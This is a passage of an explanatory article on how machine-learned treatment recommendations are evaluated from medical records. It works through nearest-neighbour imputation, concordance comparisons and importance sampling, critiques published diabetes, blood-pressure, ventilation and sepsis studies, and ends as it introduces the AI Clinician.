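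Finally, the analyst averages the neighbours' outcomes. Suppose the ten nearest patients on an SGLT2 inhibitor later had A1c values of 5.9, 6.3, 6.5, 6.8, 7.1, 7.2, 7.5, 7.9, 8.6 and 9.2. Their average is 7.3. The patient's own recorded value was 7.9, so the estimated gain is 0.6 points. The gain for one patient is very uncertain, but the random errors largely cancel when the gains are averaged over thousands of patients.

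The neighbours can have different weights. The convexified method solves for all the weights between treated and untreated patients at once, without access to the outcomes. Analysts who can see the outcomes while matching can, even unintentionally, choose the matches that give the result they hoped for.

### Two diabetes studies

Bertsimas and colleagues applied the method to diabetes in 2017, using data from Boston Medical Center on 10,806 patients, 48,140 visits and 13 drug regimens. They predicted a patient's A1c on each regimen from the nearest neighbours who had received it, and recommended the regimen with the lowest prediction only if the predicted improvement was more than 0.8 points. To score the recommendation, they found separate neighbours in data that had not been used to make it. The 0.44-point gain at visits where the algorithm and the doctors disagreed comes from this scoring.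 MIT Sloan reported that the team was working with doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital to organise a clinical trial.

Zheng and colleagues use a neural network to make recommendations and neighbours only to score them. Their records cover 16,665 patients at NYU Langone Health between 2009 and 2017. They trained the network on a random 60% of the patients and tested it on the other 40%. According to the supplement, the neighbours came from encounters "not used for training". The study evaluates four policies, one each for blood glucose, blood pressure and cardiovascular risk, and one for all three together. The table gives the results for discrepant encounters, using recorded outcomes for the clinicians and imputed outcomes for the policies.

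| Policy | Discrepant encounters | Measure | Clinicians | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 15,578 (13.9%) | Mean A1c | 8.09% | 7.80% |
| | | A1c above 8% | 42.5% | 34.8% |
| Blood pressure | 20,251 (17.1%) | Mean systolic pressure | 132.35 mmHg | 131.77 mmHg |
| | | Above 140 mmHg | 26.6% | 16.1% |
| Cardiovascular risk | 946 (1.6%) | Mean risk score | 17.18% | 13.65% |
| | | Risk above 20% | 31.6% | 25.1% |
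| Combined | 102,184 (28.9%) | Mean A1c | 7.19% | 7.14% |
| | | A1c above 8% | 20.4% | 16.1% |
| | | Mean systolic pressure | 129.58 mmHg | 129.40 mmHg |
| | | Above 140 mmHg | 20.5% | 9.6% |
| | | Mean risk score | 25.61% | 21.89% |
| | | Risk above 20% | 54.8% | 47.3% |

Every row favours the policy, and the paper gives a P-value below 0.001 for each, but the intervals are too narrow. For the glucose policy, the 95% interval for the fall in A1c runs from 0.28 to 0.32. The calculation treats imputed A1c values as laboratory measurements and the 15,578 encounters as independent. Those encounters come from a test group of about 6,700 patients, many of whom appear repeatedly and may share neighbours.

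### Later versions

Several groups have since changed how the method defines similarity or how it turns predictions into recommendations. *Causal nearest neighbor rules for optimal treatment regimes* (2017) also derives the treatment rule from neighbours. Chen and Paschalidis returned to Boston Medical Center's records. Because health records contain many entry errors, they calculated the distance weights with a regression that is less sensitive to outliers. They also made the recommendation random, giving each treatment a probability proportional to e^(−ξŷ), where ŷ is the predicted A1c and ξ is a tuning constant. A lower predicted A1c means a higher probability, and with a very large ξ the rule always picks the lowest prediction, as Bertsimas and colleagues did. When two drugs have nearly equal predictions, the random rule chooses each about half the time, whereas the fixed rule always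 chooses the lower one, even if the difference is only 0.01. In their results, the two rules performed about equally well.

Hu and colleagues applied the same approach to 42,752 people with high blood pressure, dividing their histories into 432,096 periods of 90 days. The estimated average fall in systolic pressure was 14.2 mmHg under the model's recommendations and 8.35 under usual care. Only 28.9% of the recommendations matched what the doctors had prescribed. Two results call for caution. Where the model recommended a switch, Hu and colleagues report an average fall of 14.65 mmHg, which they describe as 13.48% better than staying on the current drug. That is a gain of about 1.7 mmHg, but their table implies nearly 6. The model also seemed to do best by taking drugs away. For the 9,196 visits at which patients were on several drugs, the estimated fall was 14.33 mmHg on a single drug and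 8.07 on the combination. Doctors usually add a second drug because the first was not enough, so the similar patients on one drug probably had blood pressure that was easier to control.

Other work learns the distance from the data. *Safe and Interpretable Estimation of Optimal Treatment Regimes* (2023), which concerns anti-seizure drugs, uses a learned distance to identify the clinical and pharmacological features that affect the outcome. *C-kNN-LSH* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) aims to estimate how the severity of Long COVID would have developed if patients had received a vaccine dose at a different time. It uses data from 13,511 study participants followed for up to 700 days. Each history includes hundreds of clinical variables and dense readings from wearable sensors, and with so many variables no two patients are close. A neural network therefore compresses each history into a short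 list of numbers, and the method looks for neighbours among these lists. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts similar lists into the same bucket, so the computer need not compare every pair.

Compressing a patient's history adds the assumption that the short version keeps every confounder. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not follow from the full history containing them all. Their training also penalises the compressed version for carrying information about which treatment the patient received, which makes the treatment groups look more alike and neighbours easier to find. But an analyst must match on the reasons for a treatment choice, so the penalty could remove a confounder along with the harmless differences.

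### A smaller spread that looks like better control

The blood-pressure rows of the NYU table seem inconsistent. The policy lowers the mean by only 0.58 mmHg, yet the share of encounters above 140 falls from 26.6% to 16.1%. For the combined policy, the mean falls by 0.18 mmHg and the share above 140 drops by more than half.

The reason is visible in the paper's standard errors. Multiplying the standard error of a mean by the square root of the number of observations, here √20,251, gives the standard deviation. For the blood-pressure policy, this is about 15.7 mmHg for the clinicians' outcomes and 8.5 for the policy's. The policy's outcomes vary less because each is an average over about ten patients, while each of the clinicians' is a single patient's blood pressure. If systolic pressure has a standard deviation of about 14 mmHg among similar patients, and about 7 from one kind of patient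 to another, single readings will have a standard deviation of 15.7 and averages of ten will have one of 8.3, close to the paper's figures.

A normal approximation, which the paper does not make, separates the effect of the lower mean from that of the smaller spread. A normal curve with the clinicians' mean and spread puts 31% of encounters above 140, compared with the recorded 26.6%, so the approximation is rough. Lowering the mean to 131.77 without changing the spread gives 30%, a fall of 1.3 percentage points. Also reducing the spread to 8.5 gives about 17%, close to the 16.1% in the table. Nearly all of the apparent improvement in control therefore comes from comparing averages with individual outcomes. By the same calculation, the change in the mean accounts for less than half a percentage point of the combined policy's reported drop of nearly 11 points.

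The glucose figures are less distorted, because the 8% threshold lies between the two means, and narrowing a distribution has little effect on the share below a threshold near its centre. If A1c has a standard deviation of about 1.8 in this group, as it did at the discrepant visits, the fall in the mean alone would bring about 6 percentage points of encounters below 8%, compared with the reported 7.7. But the abstract presents all of these shares together as its main result, with no indication that the blood-pressure one is largely an artefact.

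The same thing happens in the group of 1,000 patients from the previous section. Suppose an analyst imputes the outcome on A for the 120 mild patients who received B, using ten neighbours for each. On average eight of the ten did well, so the imputed values average 0.80, which correctly implies 96 good outcomes. If the analyst instead counts every patient with an imputed value above 0.5 as doing well, the total is about 116, which is about 20 too many, because the cutoff treats a probable good outcome as certain.

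One remedy is to impute both arms, estimating the outcomes on the prescribed drug from neighbours too, so that averages are compared with averages. *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions* (2025) checks its estimated effects of surgery this way, using the difference in outcome between each patient's nearest treated neighbour and nearest untreated neighbour. With several neighbours per arm, both shares above 140 will still be too low, but the policy will no longer gain from the mismatch.

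Another remedy is to draw one neighbour at random and use that patient's outcome. Outcomes drawn this way vary as much as real patients' outcomes, so the analyst can count how many exceed the threshold. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the counts is equivalent to recording the share of each patient's neighbours who exceed the threshold. In the worked example, two of the ten neighbours had an A1c above 8%, so the patient should count as 0.2 of an uncontrolled case, whereas using the imputed value of 7.3% would count the patient as controlled. *Learning Counterfactual Distributions via Kernel Nearest Neighbors* (2024) develops the idea more generally by using neighbours to estimate the whole distribution of the missing outcome instead of its average.

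### Neighbours of extreme patients are less extreme

The mean can be wrong too. Few patients have an A1c of 12%, and more are at 11% than at 13%, so the ten nearest neighbours of a patient at 12% will mostly have lower values, averaging perhaps 11.5%. If each point of A1c today carries over as 0.7 points six months later, the neighbours' outcomes will be 0.35 points better on average than the patient's would have been on the same drug. The patient will then appear to benefit from switching to that drug even if the switch does nothing.

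The error is reversed for patients with an unusually low A1c, because their neighbours are worse off than they are. In a group centred on the average patient, the two errors roughly cancel. But A1c was higher in the glucose policy's discrepant encounters than elsewhere, so the net error there probably favours the policy.

The estimated gains in A1c were larger in subgroups with a higher mean under the clinicians, which is the pattern this error would produce. Among patients aged 60 or under, the mean was 8.53% and the estimated gain 0.47 points, compared with 7.82% and 0.19 among older patients. For Black patients the figures were 8.55% and 0.39, and for white patients 7.81% and 0.28. Sicker patients may really have more to gain from better prescribing, and the table cannot distinguish between the two explanations. For blood pressure, the paper describes the policy's benefit as consistent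 across subgroups, but its table shows pressure rising by 0.68 mmHg among patients aged 60 or under and by 2.62 among patients who were neither Black nor white. The latter group's mean under the clinicians, 129.79, was the lowest of any subgroup.

Zheng and colleagues also imputed outcomes for the treatments that patients actually received, which gives some idea of the size of the error. Across those encounters, the imputed systolic pressure averaged 128.55 mmHg and the recorded pressure 128.68, so the imputation was 0.13 too low. This error is small compared with the spread of blood pressure but large compared with the estimated gains. It is more than a fifth of the blood-pressure policy's gain of 0.58 and most of the combined policy's 0.18. For A1c, the imputed average was 0.03 too low, which is a tenth of the glucose policy's gain of 0.30 and more than half of the combined policy's 0.05.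 The error in the discrepant encounters may be larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero.

Imputing both arms also helps, because the neighbours on the prescribed drug are less extreme than the patient too, so much of the error cancels. Analysts can also exclude patients who have no close neighbours, though the estimate then covers fewer patients, or adjust the neighbours' outcomes with a regression. If the neighbours average 11.5% at baseline, the patient is at 12%, and the regression predicts an outcome 0.7 points higher for each extra point at baseline, the analyst adds 0.35 points to the imputed value.

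Wang and colleagues build a correction of this kind into their estimator. They start from an outcome model's prediction for each neighbour and add the difference between the neighbour's real outcome and that prediction, divided by the estimated probability of the treatment. In their formula, a neighbour who did not receive the treatment would contribute a prediction but no correction, and dividing by the probability makes up for those missing corrections. But the algorithm searches only among patients who received the treatment, so no corrections are missing. If the probability is 0.25 and the model predicts 0.2 too low, the formula adds 0.8 where 0.2 was needed. The search would have to include patients on the other treatments for the correction to work as intended.

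### The best of thirteen predictions

A rule that recommends the regimen with the lowest predicted A1c tends to pick one whose prediction is too low. Suppose all 13 regimens work equally well for a patient, and each prediction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about what ten neighbours give. The lowest of the 13 predictions will be, on average, 1.67 standard deviations, or 0.50 points, below the truth. If the analyst uses the same predictions to score the recommendation, it will seem to lower A1c by half a point. With only two regimens, this false gain would be 0.17 points.

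Requiring a predicted improvement of 0.8 points prevents most of these switches. But under the same assumptions, the best prediction would still exceed the prediction for the current regimen by more than 0.8 at about 18% of visits, and switching at those visits would bring no real gain.

Bertsimas and colleagues avoided this by using separate neighbours for testing. The errors in these neighbours are new, so in the example with 13 equal regimens the gain estimated from them would average zero. The published figures suggest the precaution mattered. Chen and Paschalidis describe the rule as departing from standard care only when the predicted improvement exceeded the threshold. If so, the improvement predicted in training was at least 0.8 points at every departure, while the average estimated from the separate neighbours was 0.44.

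Evaluating a policy on separate data removes only the random part of the error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the optimism can persist even when the models are accurate on new data, the original treatments were random and the evaluation uses a separate sample. A predictive model that simplifies or smooths its estimates makes systematic errors, and it makes similar ones when refitted to another sample. The policy tends to recommend a treatment to patients for whom the first model overestimates its benefit, and the second model repeats the overestimate. Nearest-neighbour averages have systematic errors too. If neighbours on a drug are healthier than the patients to whom the policy recommends it, a new set of neighbours will be too.

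To see how large the effect can be, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities so that no assignment could improve on a random one. A standard evaluation, which fills in unseen outcomes with a model, reported employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefit of a learned policy, all but two relied on this type of evaluation. The paper concludes that researchers should stop using them. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which shows that such an evaluation can report a large gain where there is none, but not how often this happens. After an exchange with the critics, one of the refugee-matching groups developed new estimates that do not use an outcome model.

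The diabetes and blood-pressure studies differ in how vulnerable they are to errors shared by the model that recommends treatments and the model that scores them. Chen and Paschalidis compared four prediction methods for recommending treatments, and imputed the missing outcomes with the one that predicted best, which was their own. Under that imputation, their method lowered A1c by 0.56 points, the other three by 0.45 to 0.53, and standard care by 0.22. Any systematic error shared by the recommending and scoring models favours their method, so the ranking among the four means little. The diabetes part distinguished only oral from injectable drugs, which limits how much choosing the treatment with the best predicted outcome can inflate the estimate. Zheng and colleagues are better protected, since a neural network trained on other patients chose the treatments. But the network and the neighbours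 both rely on the same hospital's prescribing, so they will make the same errors wherever the records omit a doctor's reasons for prescribing.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests a common shortcut, which is to keep the policy learned from the full dataset and refit only the outcome model on other data before evaluating. This made the bias worse. The evaluation corrects the model's predictions using the recorded outcomes. A model fitted to the same records has absorbed some of their noise, which keeps the corrections small, but with a model fitted to other data, the corrections contain all of the good luck that led the policy to select those cases. Learning the policy on separate data as well removes this bias, but the result is then the value of the learning procedure, not of one particular policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware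 Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) instead changes the learning step. It chooses policies partly for the chance that their improvement will pass a significance test in a later evaluation, which gives up some of the predicted gain.

### What a high correlation tests

As evidence that the imputation works, Zheng and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between imputed and recorded outcomes for seven measurements, including 0.92 for A1c. But they need the imputation for treatments that patients did not receive, where no correlation can be calculated.

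Even for the treatments given, the correlation mostly reflects how stable A1c is. Someone whose A1c was 10% in March will probably have a high A1c in September on any drug. A prediction that ignored the drug and repeated the March value would correlate strongly with the result but would be useless for choosing between drugs. If the imputation were 0.3 points too optimistic for everyone, an error as large as the policy's estimated gain, the correlation would not change.

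This check may also have been easier than the real task, because a patient's own encounters may have been among the neighbours. Patients had about 77 encounters each on average, but the median was 12, so some had a great many. For such a patient, the most similar encounter on the same drug may be their own visit a few weeks earlier. It may even have the same A1c, because the researchers filled in missing laboratory values from previous visits. The supplement does not mention excluding a patient's own encounters from the neighbours. If they were left in, the correlation partly reflects how well a patient's outcome at one visit predicts the same patient's outcome at another. In a discrepant case, fewer of the patient's own encounters can serve as neighbours, because the doctor prescribed something other than the recommended drug and may always have done so.

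The standard errors are consistent with that suspicion. For systolic pressure, the imputed values had 77% of the spread of the recorded ones in the check, but about 55% in the discrepant encounters. When the neighbours' averages vary less from patient to patient, they distinguish patients less well, so the lower figure suggests that the imputation is less informative about the treatments patients did not receive. Some of the difference may arise because the discrepant encounters involve a different group of patients.

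## Using the patients who did receive the recommended treatment

Nearest-neighbour imputation estimates an outcome for each discrepant patient. A common shortcut skips that step and compares the discrepant patients with the concordant ones, whose records already contain the outcome of the recommended treatment. If the concordant patients did better, the recommendation looks good. In the group of 1,000 patients, the comparison gives 0.748 for concordant patients and 0.486 for discrepant ones. This gap of 0.262 comes mostly from differences in severity, and the true benefit for the discrepant patients is 0.10. Published comparisons usually adjust for recorded differences between the groups, so their results depend on how good the adjustment is.

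### Comparing patients whose doctors agreed with the policy

In *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021) used the records of 189,520 patients in Singapore. Their program selects suitable drugs using clinical guidelines, then ranks them with a deep Q-network. Among 178,489 test visits, the patient's A1c was below 7% three to six months later for 61.3% of the visits where the prescription matched the program's first choice, and for 21.5% of the others.

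The two groups were very different to begin with. Average A1c at the visit was 6.94% in the concordant group and 8.08% in the discrepant group. At 77% of concordant visits the patient was already below 7%, compared with 6% of discrepant visits. The program and the doctors mostly agreed about patients who were doing well. Sun and colleagues also report the results by A1c at the visit:

| A1c at the visit | Concordant visits | Later below 7% | Discrepant visits | Later below 7% | Gap (points) |
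|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 60,428 | 72.5% | 5,959 | 67.7% | 4.8 |
| 7–9% | 14,025 | 27.2% | 76,423 | 21.4% | 5.8 |
| Above 9% | 4,217 | 14.5% | 17,437 | 6.4% | 8.1 |
| All | 78,670 | 61.3% | 99,819 | 21.5% | 39.8 |

The gaps within the three bands average 6.1 points over the discrepant visits, less than a sixth of the raw gap. Discrepant visits are 56% of the total, so even if treatment caused the whole 6.1-point gap, the program would bring only an additional 3.4% or so of all visits to the target. The true figure could be lower, because a patient at 7.1% and a patient at 8.9% fall into the same band.

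Sun and colleagues adjust for many more characteristics by weighting and regression, and get an odds ratio of 1.73 in favour of concordant treatment. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 5.8, so the adjustment removes most of the apparent advantage. Within the lowest A1c band, however, it raises the odds ratio from 1.26 to 1.79. Part of that rise may occur because odds ratios tend to move away from 1 when a regression includes strong predictors of the outcome, even without confounding. An adjusted odds ratio therefore doesn't directly give the number of patients a policy would help.

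Even a perfect adjustment may estimate something slightly different from the policy's gain. Weighting both groups to resemble all patients gives the recommended treatment's average benefit over all of them, but the policy's gain comes only from the patients whose treatment it would change. If the policy's choice raised success by 0.20 for mild patients in the example and by 0.05 for severe ones, the average benefit would be 0.14 across all 1,000 patients but 0.093 among the 420 discrepant patients, most of whom are severe.

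The Singapore study also calculates how often each patient's treatment matched the program's recommendation over several years, and finds fewer complications and deaths among patients with higher rates of agreement. The regression adjusts for each patient's predicted risk at the start, but this cannot remove differences that develop later. Patients whose A1c stays low throughout will have high rates of agreement, because the program and the doctors agree when A1c is low, and they will also tend to have fewer complications.

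Small studies have the further problem that few patients received the recommended treatment. Di, Petch and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Health Coaching for Patients With Type 2 Diabetes Using Machine Learning*, trained a policy on 177 patients in the coaching arm of a Canadian trial. The policy chose among eight kinds of coaching at two stages. Its recommendation matched the coaching given for 31 patients at the first stage and 25 at the second. The outcome, a score combining A1c and quality of life, averaged 0.839 for patients whose coaching matched at both stages, 0.791 for those who matched at one and 0.755 for those who matched at neither. A good policy would produce this order, but the 95% interval for full agreement runs from 0.460 to 1.220. About three patients would give an interval that wide if their scores varied as much as the other patients' did. The trial assigned patients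 to coaching at random, but the coaches and patients chose the kind of coaching, so the comparison is still observational.

VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, is a recent example. A team from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic, Weill Cornell and NYU published it in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on October 1, 2026. They developed it on the records of 3,002 adults and tested it on 283 others in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic. After weighting, patients whose care was closer to the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo. Ventilator-free days are days alive and off the ventilator, usually counted over four weeks. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) points out that doctors may have agreed with the system more often about patients whose course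 was easier to manage. The weighting can correct for this only as far as the records show who those patients were.

Other studies of breathing support make the same kind of comparison. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning model for ventilation control*, which concerns patients waking from anaesthesia, outcomes were worse the more the clinicians' settings differed from the model's. In *Comparing high-flow nasal cannula and non-invasive ventilation in critical care*, patients whose first breathing support was the one a model preferred had better outcomes for intubation and for a combined measure of death in hospital and discharge to a hospice. The analysis adjusted for age, sex, severity of illness, other diseases and predicted risk of intubation, but the paper explicitly makes no causal claim. That caution is right, because sicker patients can be both less likely to receive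 the treatment a model recommends and more likely to do badly.

### Weighting the concordant patients

Importance sampling also uses the concordant patients, but it reweights them so that they stand in for the whole group. Each patient has the weight

w = π(A | X) / b(A | X),

where π(A | X) is the probability that the target policy would give the treatment the patient received, and b(A | X) is the probability that clinicians gave it to similar patients. The estimate is the average of the weighted outcomes:

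V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ.

Among patients with characteristics x, the share who received treatment a is b(a | x). Multiplying the outcomes of those who received a by π(a | x)/b(a | x) replaces that share with π(a | x), the share who would have received a under the policy. The method needs all three assumptions from the first section. If clinicians never gave the recommended treatment to patients with certain characteristics, there are no outcomes to weight, and the estimate omits those patients without warning.

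A deterministic policy recommends one treatment for each patient, so π(A | X) is 1 for concordant patients and 0 for discrepant ones. In the example, clinicians gave drug A to 80% of mild patients and drug B to 25% of severe ones. Concordant mild patients therefore have a weight of 1/0.80 = 1.25, and concordant severe patients have a weight of 1/0.25 = 4.

| Severity | Drug received | Patients | Probability of that drug | Weight | Did well | Weighted |
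|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | A | 480 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 384 | 480 |
| Mild | B | 120 | 0.20 | 0 | 84 | 0 |
| Severe | A | 300 | 0.75 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Severe | B | 100 | 0.25 | 4 | 50 | 200 |

The weighted outcomes add up to 480 + 200 = 680 good outcomes, a value of 0.680, which is correct. The discrepant patients' own outcomes don't enter this estimate, so 36 more deaths among them would leave it unchanged. Those outcomes affect only the clinicians' value of 0.638, which the analyst subtracts from 0.680 to find the gain.

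Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, is approximately

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is 1,000² / (480 × 1.25² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,350, or about 426, so the 580 concordant patients give about as much precision as 426 equally weighted ones. By a normal approximation, the 95% interval for the gain of 0.042 runs from about 0.007 to 0.077. A study of 1,000 patients with a single decision, no confounding and a policy that matches the doctors 58% of the time can therefore only just distinguish a gain of four percentage points from none.

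Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted total by the number of patients, while the weighted version divides it by the sum of the weights. The two agree in the example because the weights sum to exactly 1,000, but by chance they may not. Suppose the probabilities were still 0.80 and 0.25, but 110 severe patients received B instead of 100, and half of them did well. The weighted total would be 480 + 220 = 700, and the weights would sum to 600 + 440 = 1,040. The ordinary estimate would be 700/1,000 = 0.700, and the weighted estimate would be 700/1,040 = 0.673, which is closer to the truth.

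The weighted version also cannot produce an average outside the range of the recorded outcomes, whereas the ordinary one can give a survival rate above 100%. But the weighted version is biased, and the bias disappears only as the sample grows. For example, when one patient has all the weight, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's outcome, whatever the policy.

### Long courses leave few matching patients

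When treatment involves several decisions, a patient's weight is the product of the ratios at every visit. A deterministic policy therefore gives zero weight to any patient whose doctor departed from it even once. Zheng and colleagues' glucose policy matched the doctors at 86.1% of encounters. If agreement at each encounter were independent, about 17% of patients with 12 encounters would have nonzero weight. Their combined policy matched the doctors at 71.1% of encounters, which would leave 1.7%.

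The weights of the remaining courses also become more unequal as visits are added. Suppose the 1,000 patients made five visits instead of one, with severity varying at random between visits and doctors prescribing as before. About 66 patients would receive the recommended treatment at all five visits. Among them, a patient who was mild every time would have a weight of 1.25⁵ ≈ 3, and one who was severe every time would have a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024. The expected ratio of effective to actual sample size is 0.426 at each visit, so the effective sample size after five visits would be about 1,000 × 0.426⁵ ≈ 14 patients.

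Per-decision importance sampling saves some of this information. A treatment in September cannot change the A1c measured in June, so the method weights each reward by the product of the ratios up to that visit only:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ (wᵢ₁ × wᵢ₂ × … × wᵢₜ) Rᵢₜ.

Here wᵢₜ is the ratio for patient i at visit t, Rᵢₜ is the reward that follows and γ is the discount factor. Suppose a patient's A1c falls by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 points after three visits, and the doctor follows the policy at the first two but not the third. If the probability of the recommended treatment was 0.5 each time, the patient contributes 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8 before discounting. The ordinary method would discard this patient. A weighted version of the method divides the total at each visit by the sum of the weights at that visit.

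The per-decision formula helps most when rewards arrive steadily, as they do in diabetes. At 86.1% agreement, 64% of patients would still be concordant after three visits and 41% after six, so the estimates of earlier rewards would rest on far more patients than the estimate of the last one. When the only reward is survival at the end of a stay, the per-decision formula is the same as the ordinary one. Neither formula helps where overlap is missing altogether. In the two-visit version of the example, where the policy would have started a drug at the first visit and no doctor did, every patient has weight zero.

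One way to avoid zero weights is to soften the policy so that it occasionally gives treatments other than the recommended one. Suppose the policy in the single-visit example gave its preferred drug with probability 0.9 and the other drug with probability 0.1. All 1,000 patients would then have some weight, and the effective sample size would rise from 426 to about 516. But the estimated value, 0.670, would be for a policy that gives one patient in ten the other drug. This softened policy is also an imperfect model of doctors overriding recommendations, because real overrides are not random, and a doctor who departs from the program for a good reason may do better than the softened policy does.

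### The probability that a doctor would prescribe it

In practice, researchers don't know b(a | x) and have to estimate it from the same records. Because the weight is the reciprocal of this probability, a small error in the probability can change the result a great deal. If a model put the probability of B for severe patients at 0.20 instead of 0.25, each of the 100 patients on B would have a weight of 5. The weighted total would be 480 + 250 = 730, giving an ordinary estimate of 0.730 and a gain of 0.092, more than twice the true one. The weighted version would divide by the sum of the weights, 1,100, and give 0.664. Its gain of 0.026 would be too low because the severe patients still count for too much.

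The model therefore has to produce accurate probabilities as well as identify the most likely prescription. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* measures both for several models of how doctors treat rheumatoid arthritis. Patients often stay on the same drug for years, and a single decision tree uses many of its branches to learn this. The paper's alternative uses one tree to predict the first prescription, another to predict whether a patient will switch, and a third to predict the new drug. The three trees together had a calibration error of 1.3, compared with 2.7 for the single tree and 2.4 for a neural network that used the whole history. Dividing the decision this way brought no such improvement for sepsis, where clinicians adjust treatment continuously.

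A model can also predict the doctors' choices too well. If it memorised the records and gave every recorded treatment a probability of 1, all 580 concordant patients would have a weight of 1 and the weighted estimate would be 434/580 = 0.748. This is the raw average of the concordant group, so overfitting the behaviour policy brings back all of the confounding that the weights were meant to remove. A milder version of the problem occurs when the model includes something that affects the prescription but not the outcome, such as which doctor was on duty, because this makes the weights more extreme without removing any bias.

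The usual check on the weights is whether the weighted patients resemble the whole group. In the example, they should represent 600 mild patients and 400 severe ones, and they do, since 480 × 1.25 = 600 and 100 × 4 = 400. The mistaken probability of 0.20 would give 100 × 5 = 500 severe patients, so the error would be obvious. This check works only for recorded characteristics.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe a different check in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. They estimated the clinicians' behaviour from hospital stays in 2015–2018 and used that estimate to calculate a death rate for 2019. The result matched the recorded rate of 6.2%, which they took as a sign that their model had captured the clinicians' behaviour. But the effective sample size they report for the clinicians' policy is 6,805, the entire test set, so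 all the weights were equal. Equal weights always give the recorded death rate, so if the check used those weights, the rates would have matched even if the model was wrong.

### Policies that stay close to practice

An evaluation needs enough recorded patients who received the recommended treatments, so some researchers choose policies with this in mind. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* limits the policy to the k most common treatments in each state and gives them in the same relative proportions as doctors did. If the three most common treatments account for 80% of prescriptions in some state, the ratio of the policy's probability to the doctors' is 1/0.8 = 1.25 for each of the three and zero for the rest. With k = 1 the policy always gives the most common treatment, and as k increases it approaches current practice.

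The data cover 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and eight classes of treatment. The reward is 10 minus a disease activity score, so higher is better. The estimated value was −1.1 for the doctors, 0.7 for k = 1, 0.0 for k = 2 and −0.5 for k = 3. The effective sample size was 406 for k = 1, compared with 779 for the doctors' policy and between 3 and 7 for four policies trained by reinforcement learning. A policy that chose treatments at random had a higher estimated value than k = 1, at 1.7, but its effective sample size was 1.3 patients. Another policy chose the treatment with the best recorded outcomes among the k most common. With k = 2, this raised the estimated value from 0.0 to 1.2 and cut the effective sample size to 19.

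The gain for k = 1 may be real, since doctors who depart from common practice may do so out of habit. But they may also depart from it because the patient is unusual in a way the records don't show. If such patients tend to do badly on any treatment, a policy of always giving the most common treatment will appear to improve on current practice even if every departure was justified. The paper warns about unmeasured confounding mainly for policies that use recorded outcomes, but it can also affect policies based on common practice.

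Staying close to practice can also rule out the better policy. In the group of 1,000, drug A is the more common treatment for both mild and severe patients, so the k = 1 policy would give it to everyone. Its effective sample size would be 779, nearly twice that of the learned policy. But its value would be 0.640, a gain of only 0.002, because severe patients would never receive the drug that suits them better.

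Lee and colleagues restrict their policy differently. It decides each day whether to give hospital patients who need oxygen a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body excrete fluid. They sorted patients into 60 states and had the policy defer to clinicians in the 36 where the choice seemed to make little difference to survival. In those states the policy's probabilities are the same as the clinicians', so the ratio is 1 and the patient's weight does not change. In 22 of the other 24 states, the policy recommended what most clinicians already did. In the remaining two, it always gave the diuretic, while clinicians gave it about a third of the time.

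On 6,805 hospital stays from 2019, the effective sample size was 3,168. Without the deferral, no candidate policy had an effective sample size as large as a tenth of the validation set. The estimated death rate fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval of −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points for the reduction. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. Those stays are 32% of the total, so their 1.58-point reduction accounts for 0.50 points (0.32 × 1.58) of the overall 0.52-point reduction.

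Lee and colleagues say that the effective sample size of 550 for the disputed stays indicates high confidence. But a death rate of 2.2% among 550 patients is about 12 deaths, so a few more or fewer among the heavily weighted patients would change the estimate considerably. Effective sample size also measures only precision, so a large one doesn't establish that the older patients with mild kidney impairment who were given the diuretic were similar to those who went without. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain, and recommend a prospective study before anyone uses the policy.

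A program restricted to cases where its recommendations seem to matter will also interrupt doctors less often, and doctors who see fewer pointless alerts are less likely to ignore the useful ones.

### The AI Clinician and its critics

The best-known medical use of importance sampling is the evaluation of the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) divided patients' stays into four-hour steps. It used five dose levels each for intravenous fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, giving 25 possible treatments. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not. The researchers trained hundreds of candidate policies, softened them so that they gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time, and estimated their values by weighted importance sampling.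 They kept the candidate whose estimate had the highest lower confidence limit.

The chosen policy had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. Komorowski's group also tested it on records from other hospitals, where mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the recommendations. Plots showed that mortality was lowest when the difference between the recommended and actual dose was near zero. The results received much attention from the press and other researchers because sepsis kills many people and doctors disagree about how to dose both treatments.

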